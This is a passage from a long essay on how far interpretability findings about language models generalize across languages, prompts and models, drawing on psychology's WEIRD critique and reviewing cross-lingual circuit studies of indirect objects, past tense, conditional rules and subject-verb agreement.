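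Blasi and colleagues also describe a double standard in publishing. Researchers who study other languages have to limit their claims to those languages, while researchers who study English usually don't. This fits Yong and colleagues' finding that about half of English-only AI safety papers don't name the language they studied. Blasi and colleagues suggest that cognitive scientists should perhaps have to add "in English" to their claims until they have more diverse data.

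### Ten years after the WEIRD critique

The criticism was widely read but had little effect on who took part in experiments. *Beyond WEIRD* (Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich, 2020) cites a count that found roughly 95% of participants in studies published in *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, came from WEIRD populations in 2014 and 2017. Arnett's figure for an earlier set of journals was 96%. In developmental psychology, the share rose slightly, from 91.7% in 2008 to 92.4% in 2015.

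In *Psychological Science*, the share of studies that gave no information about their population rose from 11% in 2014 to about a quarter in 2017. This may explain why *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, 2026) gives a figure of just over 70% for the same journal in 2017. If the 95% figure covers only the studies that described their participants, it amounts to about 71% of all studies. According to The Psychologist, over 85% of the 2014 studies did not consider how culture and context might have affected their findings.

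In *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs blame the lack of progress on the narrowness of the original critique. They argue that psychology's theories and methods are as WEIRD as its participants, so recruiting different people solves only part of the problem. Similarly, a researcher who adds Turkish prompts to an existing interpretability study of indirect objects is still using a task designed around English word order.

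Some practices improved. The journal *Evolution and Human Behavior*, which published the review by Apicella and colleagues, began requiring authors to describe their samples fully, including in the abstract.

### Treating a sample as the whole population

Psychologist Herbert Clark's 1973 article *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* described the underlying statistical mistake in experiments on words. Suppose a psychologist tests 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that they read the nouns faster. A standard significance test that allows only for differences between people can support generalizing the result to new people reading the same 40 words, but not to new words. If the list happened to contain several very familiar nouns, every new group of people would reproduce the result, even though it came from the choice of nouns.

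Statisticians call a factor fixed if the claim covers only the cases tested, and random if those cases stand in for a larger population. Clark's fallacy is to analyse words as fixed and then make a claim about words in general. In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni extended the argument to tasks, experimenters, research sites and anything else that a study samples. One of his examples is the finding that describing a face makes it harder to recognise. Many laboratories worked together to replicate it with a large number of participants, but they all used the same video of a robbery, so they obtained a precise estimate of the effect for only that video.

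The same argument applies to languages and prompts. Suppose that a researcher changes a component inside a model and measures how strongly this affects the answer to each prompt. Let $s_L$ be the standard deviation of the true average effect across languages, and $s_P$ the standard deviation across prompts within a language. The average of $n$ prompts in one language has a prompt error with variance $s_P^2/n$. The language itself also differs from the average of all languages, with variance $s_L^2$. Averaging over $L$ independently chosen languages divides both by $L$:

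$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{s_L^2}{L} + \frac{s_P^2}{Ln}$$

Adding prompts in the same language reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard error, the square root of this variance, for the invented values $s_L = 0.2$ and $s_P = 0.5$.

| Languages | Prompts in each | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.200 |
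| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.047 |

With these values, a hundred prompts spread over 20 languages give a better estimate than a million prompts in English. A researcher who ignored the language term would calculate a standard error of 0.016 from 1,000 English prompts, about a thirteenth of the correct figure. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the data, because a study of one language contains no information about $s_L$. The 0.016 figure would be correct for a claim only about English.

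Prompts have a similar structure. Wang and colleagues built 100,000 sentences from 15 templates. If the effect varies mainly between templates, those sentences provide closer to 15 independent observations.

The formula also assumes that the languages are independent draws, which they rarely are. Blasi and colleagues discuss research linking grammar to economic behaviour, including a finding that people save more if their language has no obligatory future tense. They warn that related languages often share a cultural history as well as a grammar, so two such languages may not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

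To extend the example, suppose that 30% of the variance between languages lies between language families and the rest within them. Twenty languages from twenty families still give a standard error of 0.047. Twenty languages from a single family give 0.117, and adding more languages from that family could not bring it below 0.11. Even the unusually broad study by Gidi and colleagues has this problem, because Hindi, Persian and Urdu, three of its few non-European languages, belong to the Indo-European family, like most European languages.

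In the example, even a researcher who knew the average exactly would be uncertain about the next language by about 0.2, because individual languages typically differ from the average by that much. A person who needs to know how a model handles Turkish therefore has to test Turkish or find a closely related language whose results predict it well.

### When a narrow sample is enough

All of this matters much less if $s_L$ is small, and in psychology the corresponding variation between samples is sometimes small. In Many Labs 2 (2018), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychological experiments with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the original findings replicated. The study detected variation between samples for 11 of the 28 effects, and this variation was more than slight for only one. More and less WEIRD samples gave similar results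 on the whole, and results varied more from one effect to another than from one place to another.

This consistency seriously challenges the expectation that results will differ from country to country, but it is weaker evidence for universality than it looks. About half the original findings did not replicate, and an effect that is absent everywhere cannot vary in size. Apicella and colleagues also object to collecting whatever samples are convenient, because this can miss the differences that matter. In their example, a personality model with five broad traits looked universal because it had held up among urban students around the world, but two quite different dimensions fitted the data best among the Tsimane. Agreement among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese circuits could be misleading in the same way.

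An effect can also have the same direction everywhere but vary in size. Apicella and colleagues describe an online study of moral dilemmas with over a million participants. In every country, people were less willing to sacrifice someone as a means of saving others than to accept a death as a side effect of saving them, but their overall willingness to accept either varied a great deal between countries. A model component could likewise matter for grammatical agreement in every language but matter much more in some than in others. The claim that "the circuit generalises" would then be true but not very informative.

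Douglas Mook defended narrow samples in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He argued that many good experiments don't need external validity, which is the extent to which a finding holds beyond the cases studied. His best-known example is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in terry cloth, and they clung to the cloth mother even when only the wire one provided milk. This contradicted the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them. Harlow was testing that theory's prediction, so he didn't need to estimate how often wild monkeys prefer cloth.

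Wang and colleagues' circuit is valuable for much the same reason. Finding it in a single English model was enough to establish that a transformer can choose the right name by ruling out the repeated one. One counterexample can also refute a claim about all languages. But Mook's argument doesn't extend to claims about what language models usually do, because those are claims about a population and need a sample of it.

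### How far the comparison with people holds

Language models are much easier to experiment on than people. A psychologist who compares English and Turkish speakers also compares two school systems and two economies, and Blasi and colleagues admit that separating the effects of language from those of culture is hard. A researcher with a multilingual model can put the same question to the same network in both languages and patch activations between the two runs. With enough computing power, the researcher could train two models that differ only in the language of their training text. Adding a language takes no fieldwork, but it requires someone who knows the language well enough to write good prompts.

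Researchers can also rerun an experiment on a model and get exactly the same result, which psychologists can't do with people. This rules out some kinds of error, but it can make a finding seem more certain than it is. Rerunning the same English prompts a thousand times adds no new languages or prompts, so both terms in the formula stay the same and the identical results count as only one.

The comparison with psychology is least exact on what counts as a participant. Testing 20 languages in one multilingual model is more like testing one person who speaks 20 languages than visiting 20 societies, because the languages share the same weights, tokeniser and training run. If the model's English and French circuits match, this may reflect something about the two languages, or only how this model had to fit them into limited capacity.

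A claim about language models in general therefore needs another term in the formula, $s_M^2/M$, where $M$ is the number of models and $s_M$ is the standard deviation between them. If $s_M$ is also 0.2, a study of 20 languages in one model has a standard error of about 0.21, slightly larger than that of the study of a thousand English prompts when the claim concerned one model. Psychologists can at least say what population they want to sample, but for models this is unclear. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what a representative sample of models would be.

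English is also a risky language to generalise from. Henrich and colleagues would accept a narrow sample if there were good evidence of little variation, or if the sample lay near the middle of the range. Nobody has shown that circuits in general vary little across languages. In training data, English lies at the extreme of the range, because most models have seen far more of it than of any other language. American undergraduates were similarly extreme in several of the experiments that Henrich and colleagues reviewed.

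Languages, prompts and models are three separate samples, and a large sample of one does not make up for a small sample of another. Rai and colleagues varied the prompts and the models but not the language, while Gidi and colleagues varied the languages and the models but not the prompt pattern. Neither study would have detected a mechanism that appears only when a Turkish speaker departs from the usual word order.

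## What it means for two languages to share a circuit

A researcher who samples twenty languages still has to decide what would count as finding the same circuit in each of them. The claim that English and Chinese share a circuit can mean at least four things:

| Claim | What a researcher checks |
|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The model answers correctly in both languages |
| Same algorithm | The model goes through the same steps to reach the answer |
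| Same components | The same heads and MLPs carry out those steps |
| Exchangeable values | A value or intervention taken from one language works in the other |

The claims get stronger down the table, though not strictly. The third claim doesn't apply to two separately trained models, which can use the same algorithm without sharing any components, because the fifth head of a layer in one model has no special relation to the fifth head of the same layer in the other.

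### Same answers from different algorithms

One task can have several solutions, as Sun and Toneva (2026) demonstrated in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* with transformers they programmed by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 variants of each program, with different weights and layouts but the same method. All 600 models scored at least 96%, so it was impossible to tell from accuracy which ones sorted and which ones counted.

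The congruity test compares two models' algorithms without anyone having to specify what they are. Altering parts of model A that play no role in the task produces a variant that should still use A's algorithm. If model B uses that algorithm too, the internal activity of A's variants should resemble B's about as closely as it resembles A's. A score of 1 means the test cannot distinguish the two models, and 0 means it always can. Scores among the sorting programs averaged 0.43, while scores between sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01.

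On indirect object identification (IOI), congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. Researchers who had earlier traced the circuits directly also found differences between the families. Both families are English models, so two models can solve the same task quite differently even when they share a language.

### Same components with different signals

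Within a single multilingual model, researchers can check whether the same components matter in both languages. They can score each head's importance in each language and correlate the two sets of scores, or they can keep only the top-scoring heads or connections, say the top 5%, and measure their overlap. Both measures need a baseline from within one language. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the average overlap between English variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what they varied.

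A more demanding test is whether one language's circuit can do the other's job. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) defines such a test for pairs of tasks, and it works the same way for languages. To try the English circuit on Chinese, a researcher runs the model on a Chinese prompt and replaces everything outside the English circuit with values from a corrupted Chinese prompt. Since even the Chinese circuit may not reproduce the full model's behaviour exactly, it helps to divide the English circuit's faithfulness by the Chinese circuit's own:

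$$\text{relative faithfulness} = \frac{F(\text{Chinese prompts, English circuit})}{F(\text{Chinese prompts, Chinese circuit})}$$

This ratio can be high even when overlap is low. Llama 3.1's IOI circuits for names and letters overlapped by only 0.38, but the ratio is 0.85 on the prompts with letters.

None of these measures shows what information the components carry. Comparing only lists of components would miss the differences that Franco and colleagues found in their four-language study of IOI. mGPT used mostly the same heads and MLPs in every language, but the signals between them were often language-specific. Gemma-2 2B also used most of the same components in every language, but its circuits grouped by language rather than by name order.

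### Distributed alignment search

The strongest claim in the table is about values inside the model, and testing it requires swapping those values between runs. Copying the whole residual stream from an English run into a Chinese one would also copy information specific to English, and a single neuron rarely corresponds to a single property. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find which part of the vector to swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching after a change of axes.

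Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a tiny network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons, which hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the inputs (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for all others.

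Suppose a researcher tests whether the network stores the two inputs separately by running it on (0, 1) and swapping in the first input from a run on (1, 1). If it does, both inputs should now count as 1 and the answer should become "true". Swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the idea looks wrong. But if the researcher first rotates the two values back by 20 degrees, the first axis holds only the first input. Swapping along that axis and then undoing the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". The network does store the inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

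In a real model nobody knows the right axes in advance, so DAS learns them. Let the columns of a matrix $Q$ be perpendicular directions of length one, which together span the part of the vector to swap (a subspace). The patched vector is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The vector now has the source run's values inside the subspace and keeps the base run's values everywhere else. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model stores whether the subject is plural, and works out how each swap should change the answer if the hypothesis is right. Training then adjusts $Q$, but not the model's weights, so that the patched model gives those answers as often as possible. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. In the original method, the researcher chooses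 how many directions to use. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number.

To test causal transfer, a researcher can learn $Q$ from English prompts and use it unchanged to swap values between Turkish prompts. Success would show that the model stores the property along the same directions in both languages. Swapping a value from an English run into a Turkish one is a stricter test, because the values along those directions must also match.

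A subspace can get a perfect score from DAS and still be misinterpreted. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". They found a subspace that seemed to store whether one word implies the other, and swapping it gave the predicted answer every time. But a second round of DAS split the subspace almost perfectly into one part for the identity of each word, which showed that the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. DAS could also raise its score on an untrained network with random weights if the network was large enough, because a larger space gives the search more to exploit. Testing a subspace on new words or in a second language is a good guard against both errors.

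A head can matter in one prompt without its output having the same effect in another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a set of five heads that Qwen2.5-7B needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating the set damaged the answers, and restoring the most important head's output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke could also read the kind of task from the heads' activity. But moving the most important head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while a control patch that left the operation unchanged raised it by 1.34. The head was evidently carrying general information about the prompt, not an instruction to add.

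Quirke ran the full set of controls on roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and no head transferred a computation cleanly in any of them, though other components might. Even when both prompts are in English, a head can pass the usual tests of importance without transferring a computation cleanly, so a similar failure between English and Turkish would not necessarily be due to language.

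### Comparing circuits in different models

Some comparisons between languages are also comparisons between models, for example when one model learned only English and the other only Chinese. Trott asks what "the same circuit" could mean in such a case and proposes five axes of correspondence:

| Axis | What matches between the models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components do the same job |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
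| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations |

Trott considers only the functional match strictly necessary. The other axes describe how far the similarity goes, and a match on several of them strengthens the case that the circuits are the same.

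Trott tested two of the axes on 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token. The models were four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random seeds. Trott measured the heads' attention at 16 points in training, using sentences from ten English stories.

The sharp rise in attention to the previous token consistently came at around 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens), and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak. The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads tended to appear in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and relative depth varied even more across model sizes. If the layer differs between seeds of one English model, we can infer very little about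 Chinese from finding a head one layer later in a separately trained Chinese model.

The experiment measured where heads attend but did not test whether the models' answers depend on them. All the models learned from the same English data, so the consistent timing may not extend to other languages. In Turkish, for instance, words tend to take more tokens, so the previous token would more often belong to the same word, which could make a 1-back head useful earlier or later in training.

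Trott argues that even if automated tools could trace the circuit again in every new model, researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike, and in what respects, to make sense of the results. Similarly, tracing a separate circuit for each of 7,000 languages would not explain why some of the circuits matched.

### Indirect objects in English and Chinese

Zhang and colleagues made the best-known attempt to compare circuits between two languages. They began with indirect object identification (IOI) because English and Chinese can express it in nearly the same way. Their Chinese sentences use the particle 把, which places the object before the verb, so the prompt can stop after "gave" and the recipient comes next. ChatGPT translated the 15 templates and the names, and native speakers checked the translations.

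The first model, BLOOM-560M, is multilingual and performs the task well in both languages. It ranked the correct name above the other name in 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones, and above every other possible answer in 96% and 93%. For 50 prompts in each language, Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each head made a sizeable contribution to the residual stream. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese. As a control, they compared English IOI with an unrelated English task, forming the past tense, and found a correlation of 0.48.

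Changing the language therefore altered the use of heads less than changing the task did. Without the control, 0.72 would be hard to interpret, because even two tasks with little in common reach 0.48. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many of the heads shared by the two English tasks were also active in Chinese IOI, and suggest that these heads may matter for a wide range of tasks. An upper benchmark, such as the correlation between two English wordings of IOI, would also help.

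Zhang and colleagues then used path patching to identify what the heads do, and found that most of the important heads had the same role in both languages. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it covers the heads' functions as well as their locations. They conclude that BLOOM uses a single circuit for both languages. But neither method moves a value from an English run into a Chinese one, so the heads could still be passing different signals in each language, as Franco and colleagues later found in other models.

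The second comparison was between two separately trained models with the same architecture, GPT-2 small for English and a distilled version of CPM for Chinese. Both contain Duplicate Token, Induction, S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads. The Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 and in layers 8, 9 and 11 of CPM. In Trott's terms, the circuits match in function, mostly in their relations, and roughly in position, even though the models learned from entirely different text.

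The two models differ in how they suppress names. GPT-2 has Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the name that the Name Movers would copy. CPM has none, but it has a Copy Suppression Head, which takes its information directly from the heads that detect the repetition and lowers the score of the repeated name. Copy suppression is not specific to Chinese models, since other researchers had already found it in Pythia, an English model. CPM is also much worse at the task. It scored the correct name above the repeated one in 84.5% of prompts, against 99.5% for GPT-2, and made it the top answer in 57.5%, against 97.5%. With one model per language, a difference between the circuits could come from the language, the training run or CPM's weaker performance.

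### Past tense in English and Chinese

Zhang and colleagues' other task tested the past tense. After "Now I visit. Yesterday I also", the model should produce "visited" in English, while in Chinese it only needs to repeat the verb. They used 62 regular English verbs and their translations, and switched to Qwen2-0.5B because BLOOM was much weaker at the Chinese version.

They identified three groups of components and zero-ablated each in turn. In this table, "places" are positions in the model's ranking of possible next tokens:

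| Ablated components | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Copy heads (layer 21) | Past-tense verbs fall 142 places on average | Verbs fall 202 places |
| Past-tense heads (layer 19) | Present-tense verbs rise 83 places, the correct verb hardly moves | The correct verb rises 5 places |
| MLPs in the last few layers | Correct top answers fall from 58% to 18% | Correct top answers fall from about 26% to 24% |

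The model needs the copy heads in both languages. These heads promote the verb in the prompt and words related to it. The past-tense heads and late MLPs matter mainly in English. Without the late MLPs, the share of English prompts on which the model preferred the past form to the present fell from 97% to 47%, about chance. The past-tense heads also promote some Chinese verbs that carry 了, a marker of completed action. They evidently hold information relevant to Chinese, but the model makes little use of it on the Chinese prompts in this experiment.

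The low Chinese accuracy is a weakness. In Chinese, the intact model's top answer was correct for only 16 of the 62 verbs, which left few correct answers for an ablation to remove. Low accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In English, the ablation removed 25 of 36 correct answers. The same proportion in Chinese would have been about 11 of 16, but the ablation removed only one.

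The Chinese task is easier by design because it only requires copying a verb, while the English task also requires changing it. The late MLPs may therefore serve inflection in general rather than English in particular. An English prompt that only requires repeating the verb would help separate the two explanations, as would a second language with past-tense endings. Work on verb agreement by Gidi and colleagues favours the inflection explanation, since sharing there depended less on the language than on whether its grammar explicitly marks agreement.

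Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited to specific tasks and datasets. The study covers two languages, both of which have enormous amounts of training text and normally put the verb between subject and object. None of the models has more than about 600 million parameters. The study still establishes that a model can use the same heads in the same roles for sentences in two unrelated languages with different scripts.

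### A conditional rule in six languages

A more recent experiment covers more languages and includes a test of causal transfer. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied how models follow a rule in the prompt, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The model has to test the condition and then choose the word. To find out where each step happens, they built four versions of every prompt:

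| Version | Rule | Number | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 7 | True | dog |
| New number | Above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 2 | False | cat |
| Swapped rule | Above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 7 | True | cat |
| Both changes | Above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 2 | False | dog |

They copied the residual stream at the last token from each of the other versions into the base run, one layer at a time. The last two versions distinguish layers that hold the result of the condition from layers that hold the answer word. If a layer holds the result of the condition, copying from "swapped rule" changes nothing, because the condition is still true. Copying from "both changes" turns the answer into "cat", because the base rule now receives "false". If the layer holds the answer word, the effects are reversed.

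In English, patches at layers 20 to 22 of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers carried the condition, and patches from layer 23 onwards carried the answer word. Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the experiment in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B and in six languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. They had decided in advance that, at the chosen layer, copying from "both changes" had to flip at least 60% of answers and copying from "swapped rule" at most 20%. Of the 18 combinations of three models and six languages, 17 passed. The exception was Tamil in Qwen3-8B, where copying from "both changes" flipped 57% of answers at the layer their selection rule picked. It passed at the layer where the condition was strongest.

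These patches show that each model tests the condition at about the same depth in every language, which is a positional match in Trott's sense. Because each patch was between prompts in the same language, they don't show that a "false" from a Tamil prompt would work in an English one. The later step, where the answer word takes over, varied more by language. In Gemma-3-12B, it happened at layer 29 in Chinese, 32 in English, Hindi and Tamil, and 35 in Indonesian and Sinhala.

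For the choice of the word, Thavarasa and Sukumar used a small version of DAS to learn a subspace that switches "dog" and "cat". In all three models it gave the predicted answer for every new English prompt, even with a single direction. They then tried the English subspace on other material in Gemma-3-4B:

| Test of the subspace learned from English "dog" and "cat" | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New English prompts with the same words | 1.00 |
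| Tamil prompts with the same words | 0.97–1.00 |
| Chinese prompts with the same words | 0.99 |
| English prompts with "fox" and "owl" | 0.013 at most |

The last row shows that the subspace is tied to two particular words. This rules out the reading suggested by the first three rows, that the model has a language-independent mechanism for choosing between a rule's two outcomes. The other two models also failed on "fox" and "owl", with success rates of about zero. Training the subspace on two word pairs at once, "dog" and "cat" together with "block" and "allow", did not help with "fox" and "owl". It did transfer partially, with up to 46% success, to "flag" and "approve", which are similar in meaning to "block" and "allow".

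The transfer of about 0.98 across languages was measured only with English answers. Thavarasa and Sukumar translated the rule and the examples but kept the answers as "dog" and "cat", so that every language had identical output tokens. This is good experimental control, but a person who writes a prompt in Tamil will usually expect an answer in Tamil. Changing the language then changes the answer words too, and the subspace failed when the answer words changed. Nobody has tested it with Tamil answers, and Thavarasa and Sukumar tested transfer between languages in only one of the three models.

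Other features of a prompt can matter as much as its language. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, gave models lists of examples such as "hot → cold, big → small" and added up the outputs of the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answer. The result, a function vector, pushes a model towards antonyms when someone adds it to the residual stream of another prompt. They tried such vectors on Llama 3.1 70B with an English prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty". They also built a second kind of vector, the concept vector, from heads whose activity was similar for the same concept in every format. These are the tokens that gained most probability, in percentage points:

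| Examples used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | Beginnings of French words for "sweet" (+31, +27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

In this case, changing the format within English did more harm than changing the language. The function vector from French examples still produced an antonym, although in the wrong language, while the one from English multiple-choice questions mostly produced punctuation.

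The concept vector was much more stable, but it came from different heads. In the four models that Opiełka and colleagues tested, the five heads with the largest causal effect did not overlap with the five whose activity was most consistent. Concept vectors also had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept. Researchers who look for a shared circuit by searching for the heads that cause the answer will therefore tend to find heads tied to a particular format or language. If they search instead for similar activity across languages, they may find heads that do little to produce the answer.

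## Subject-verb agreement and other grammar across languages

Subject-verb agreement means that a verb's form depends on its subject. It is useful for comparing languages because they apply it so differently. Spanish has a different present-tense ending for almost every person, English only adds the "-s" of "she speaks", and Swedish uses "talar" ("speak" or "speaks") for every subject. Researchers first traced an agreement circuit in two languages and have since compared several dozen. How much sharing they find between languages depends on which languages they include and what they measure.

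### One direction for number in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà began with English sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". They patched activations between runs with singular and plural subjects in Gemma 2B. Information about number was at the subject noun in the early layers and reached the final position, where the model predicts the verb, at layer 13. The head with the largest effect was head 7 of that layer (L13H7). L17H4 also helped, while L17H7 worked against the correct verb.

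Attention head L13H7 writes grammatical number along a single direction, and neuron 2069 in the same layer's MLP responds to this signal. The neuron's activation is positive after a plural subject, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative after a singular subject, which promotes "is", "has" and "was".

The Spanish circuit had the same main head and leading MLP as the English circuit. The clearest difference was that the layer 17 MLP contributed noticeably more in Spanish. One neuron in that MLP is active only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, such as Italian "sembrano" and French "ont".

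To test causal transfer, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a multiple of the direction they had found in English to the output of L13H7 while the model processed Spanish text. After singular subjects, this made plural verbs more likely than singular ones. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect after plural subjects. The other likely continuations hardly changed. In one example, "son" and "eran" (are, were) replaced "es" and "era" (is, was), while "de", "en" and "y" stayed among the ten most likely tokens.

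Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a head with the same role. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the model's preference between Spanish verb forms only after plural subjects, and weakened it after singular ones. All three models come from one developer, and English and Spanish are related languages with the same script. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not claim that the direction would work in more distant languages.

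### Neurons in five languages and in fifty-seven

An earlier study, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022), found much less sharing at the level of single neurons. The researchers translated English agreement sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They gave each neuron the value it would have had if the subject's number were different, and measured how much the model's preference between verb forms changed. Then they compared the 30 most influential neurons in each language. In XGLM, the sets overlapped significantly more than expected by chance, but most neurons were still specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, which fills gaps in a text, most overlaps were not significant.

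Mueller and colleagues mostly chose languages similar to English, reasoning that neurons not shared among these were unlikely to be shared among more distant languages. They also found that agreement relied on one set of neurons when the verb came right after its subject, as in "The athlete investigates", and on a different set when other words separated them, as in "The manager behind the bikes observes".

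These results are compatible with a shared direction in Gemma. A direction can involve many neurons, and a model can write grammatical number along the same direction in two languages but then read it with partly different neurons, as the MLP in layer 17 seems to do.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for many more languages. They gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of sentences, one correct and one with an agreement error, and selected the 1% of units (single entries of the residual stream) whose activity differed most between the two. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 71.84% of these units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical data, language pairs with more similar syntax generally shared more units.

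When units were selected separately using two halves of the English sentences for one grammatical phenomenon, the two sets shared 82.5% of their units on average, compared with about 1% for two random selections. Agreement phenomena in English and Russian shared 10%, and those in English and Chinese shared 2.2%. The Chinese figure is hard to interpret because the grammatical task changed along with the language. Chinese verbs don't agree with anything, so the Chinese sentences tested other kinds of agreement, such as the match between a noun and its classifier (a word that accompanies numerals). Kryvosheieva and colleagues confirmed by ablation that the English units affect the model's judgements, but the comparison across languages relies on activity alone.

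### Twenty-nine languages and two recovery metrics

Gidi and colleagues chose 29 languages to study when models share agreement circuitry. In the forms tested, 24 of these languages mark the subject's person or number on the verb, four do not (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish), and English falls in between. They tested BLOOM-7B1, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B.

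Each pair of prompts differed in the pronoun. There were four contrasts (I/you, I/he, we/they and he/they), each tested in both directions with 50 prompts. Gidi and colleagues patched each attention head in turn and calculated up to two scores for it. Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the logit of the correct form:

$$M_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_{\text{patch}}^{(i)}[y_{\text{clean}}] - L_{\text{corr}}^{(i)}[y_{\text{clean}}]\right)$$

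Here $L^{(i)}[y]$ is the logit of token $y$ for prompt $i$. Minimal-pair recovery is the share of the gap in logit difference that the patch closes. We calculate it as in the Mary and John example, but with the two competing verb forms in place of the names.

An invented example with the Spanish verb "comer" (to eat) shows how the scores differ. The clean prompt has the subject "tú" (you), which requires "comes", while the corrupted prompt has "yo" (I), which requires "como".

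| Run | Logit of "comes" | Logit of "como" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Corrupted, with head A patched | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with head B patched | 6 | 9 | −3 |

Both heads have a target-logit recovery of 2, because each raises "comes" from 4 to 6. But head B raises "como" just as much, so it makes the verb more likely without helping to choose its form. Head B's minimal-pair recovery is 0, while head A's is (1 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.5. Target-logit recovery can be used for Swedish, but minimal-pair recovery cannot, because both pronouns take the same verb form and there is no difference to recover.

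Gidi and colleagues then correlated the absolute values of the per-head scores between pairs of languages within the same model. Under minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation between inflecting languages was 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50 for replacing "they" with "we" to 0.69 for replacing "I" with "you". The similarity was not confined to closely related languages, though individual pairs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Under target-logit recovery, similarity was lower and more variable.

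Sharing is probably strongest for the inflectional contrast because subtracting one verb form's logit from the other's removes many other effects. Heads that recognise the verb or detect the prompt's language raise both logits, so their contributions largely cancel. This leaves the choice of person or number, which Spanish and Finnish share despite their very different endings. Lower noise may also explain part of the increase, since random variation that affects both logits cancels too.

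The figure of 0.59 has no within-language baseline, such as the correlation between two sets of Spanish verbs, so it is hard to say how close the circuits are to identical. Dropping the signs also means that a head can count as similar even if it promotes the correct form in one language and suppresses it in another. However, the pattern does not seem to be a by-product of model quality. Neither model size nor accuracy in a language consistently predicted similarity, and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) changed little. Similarity tended to rise during BLOOM-1B7's training.

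### English in the third person singular

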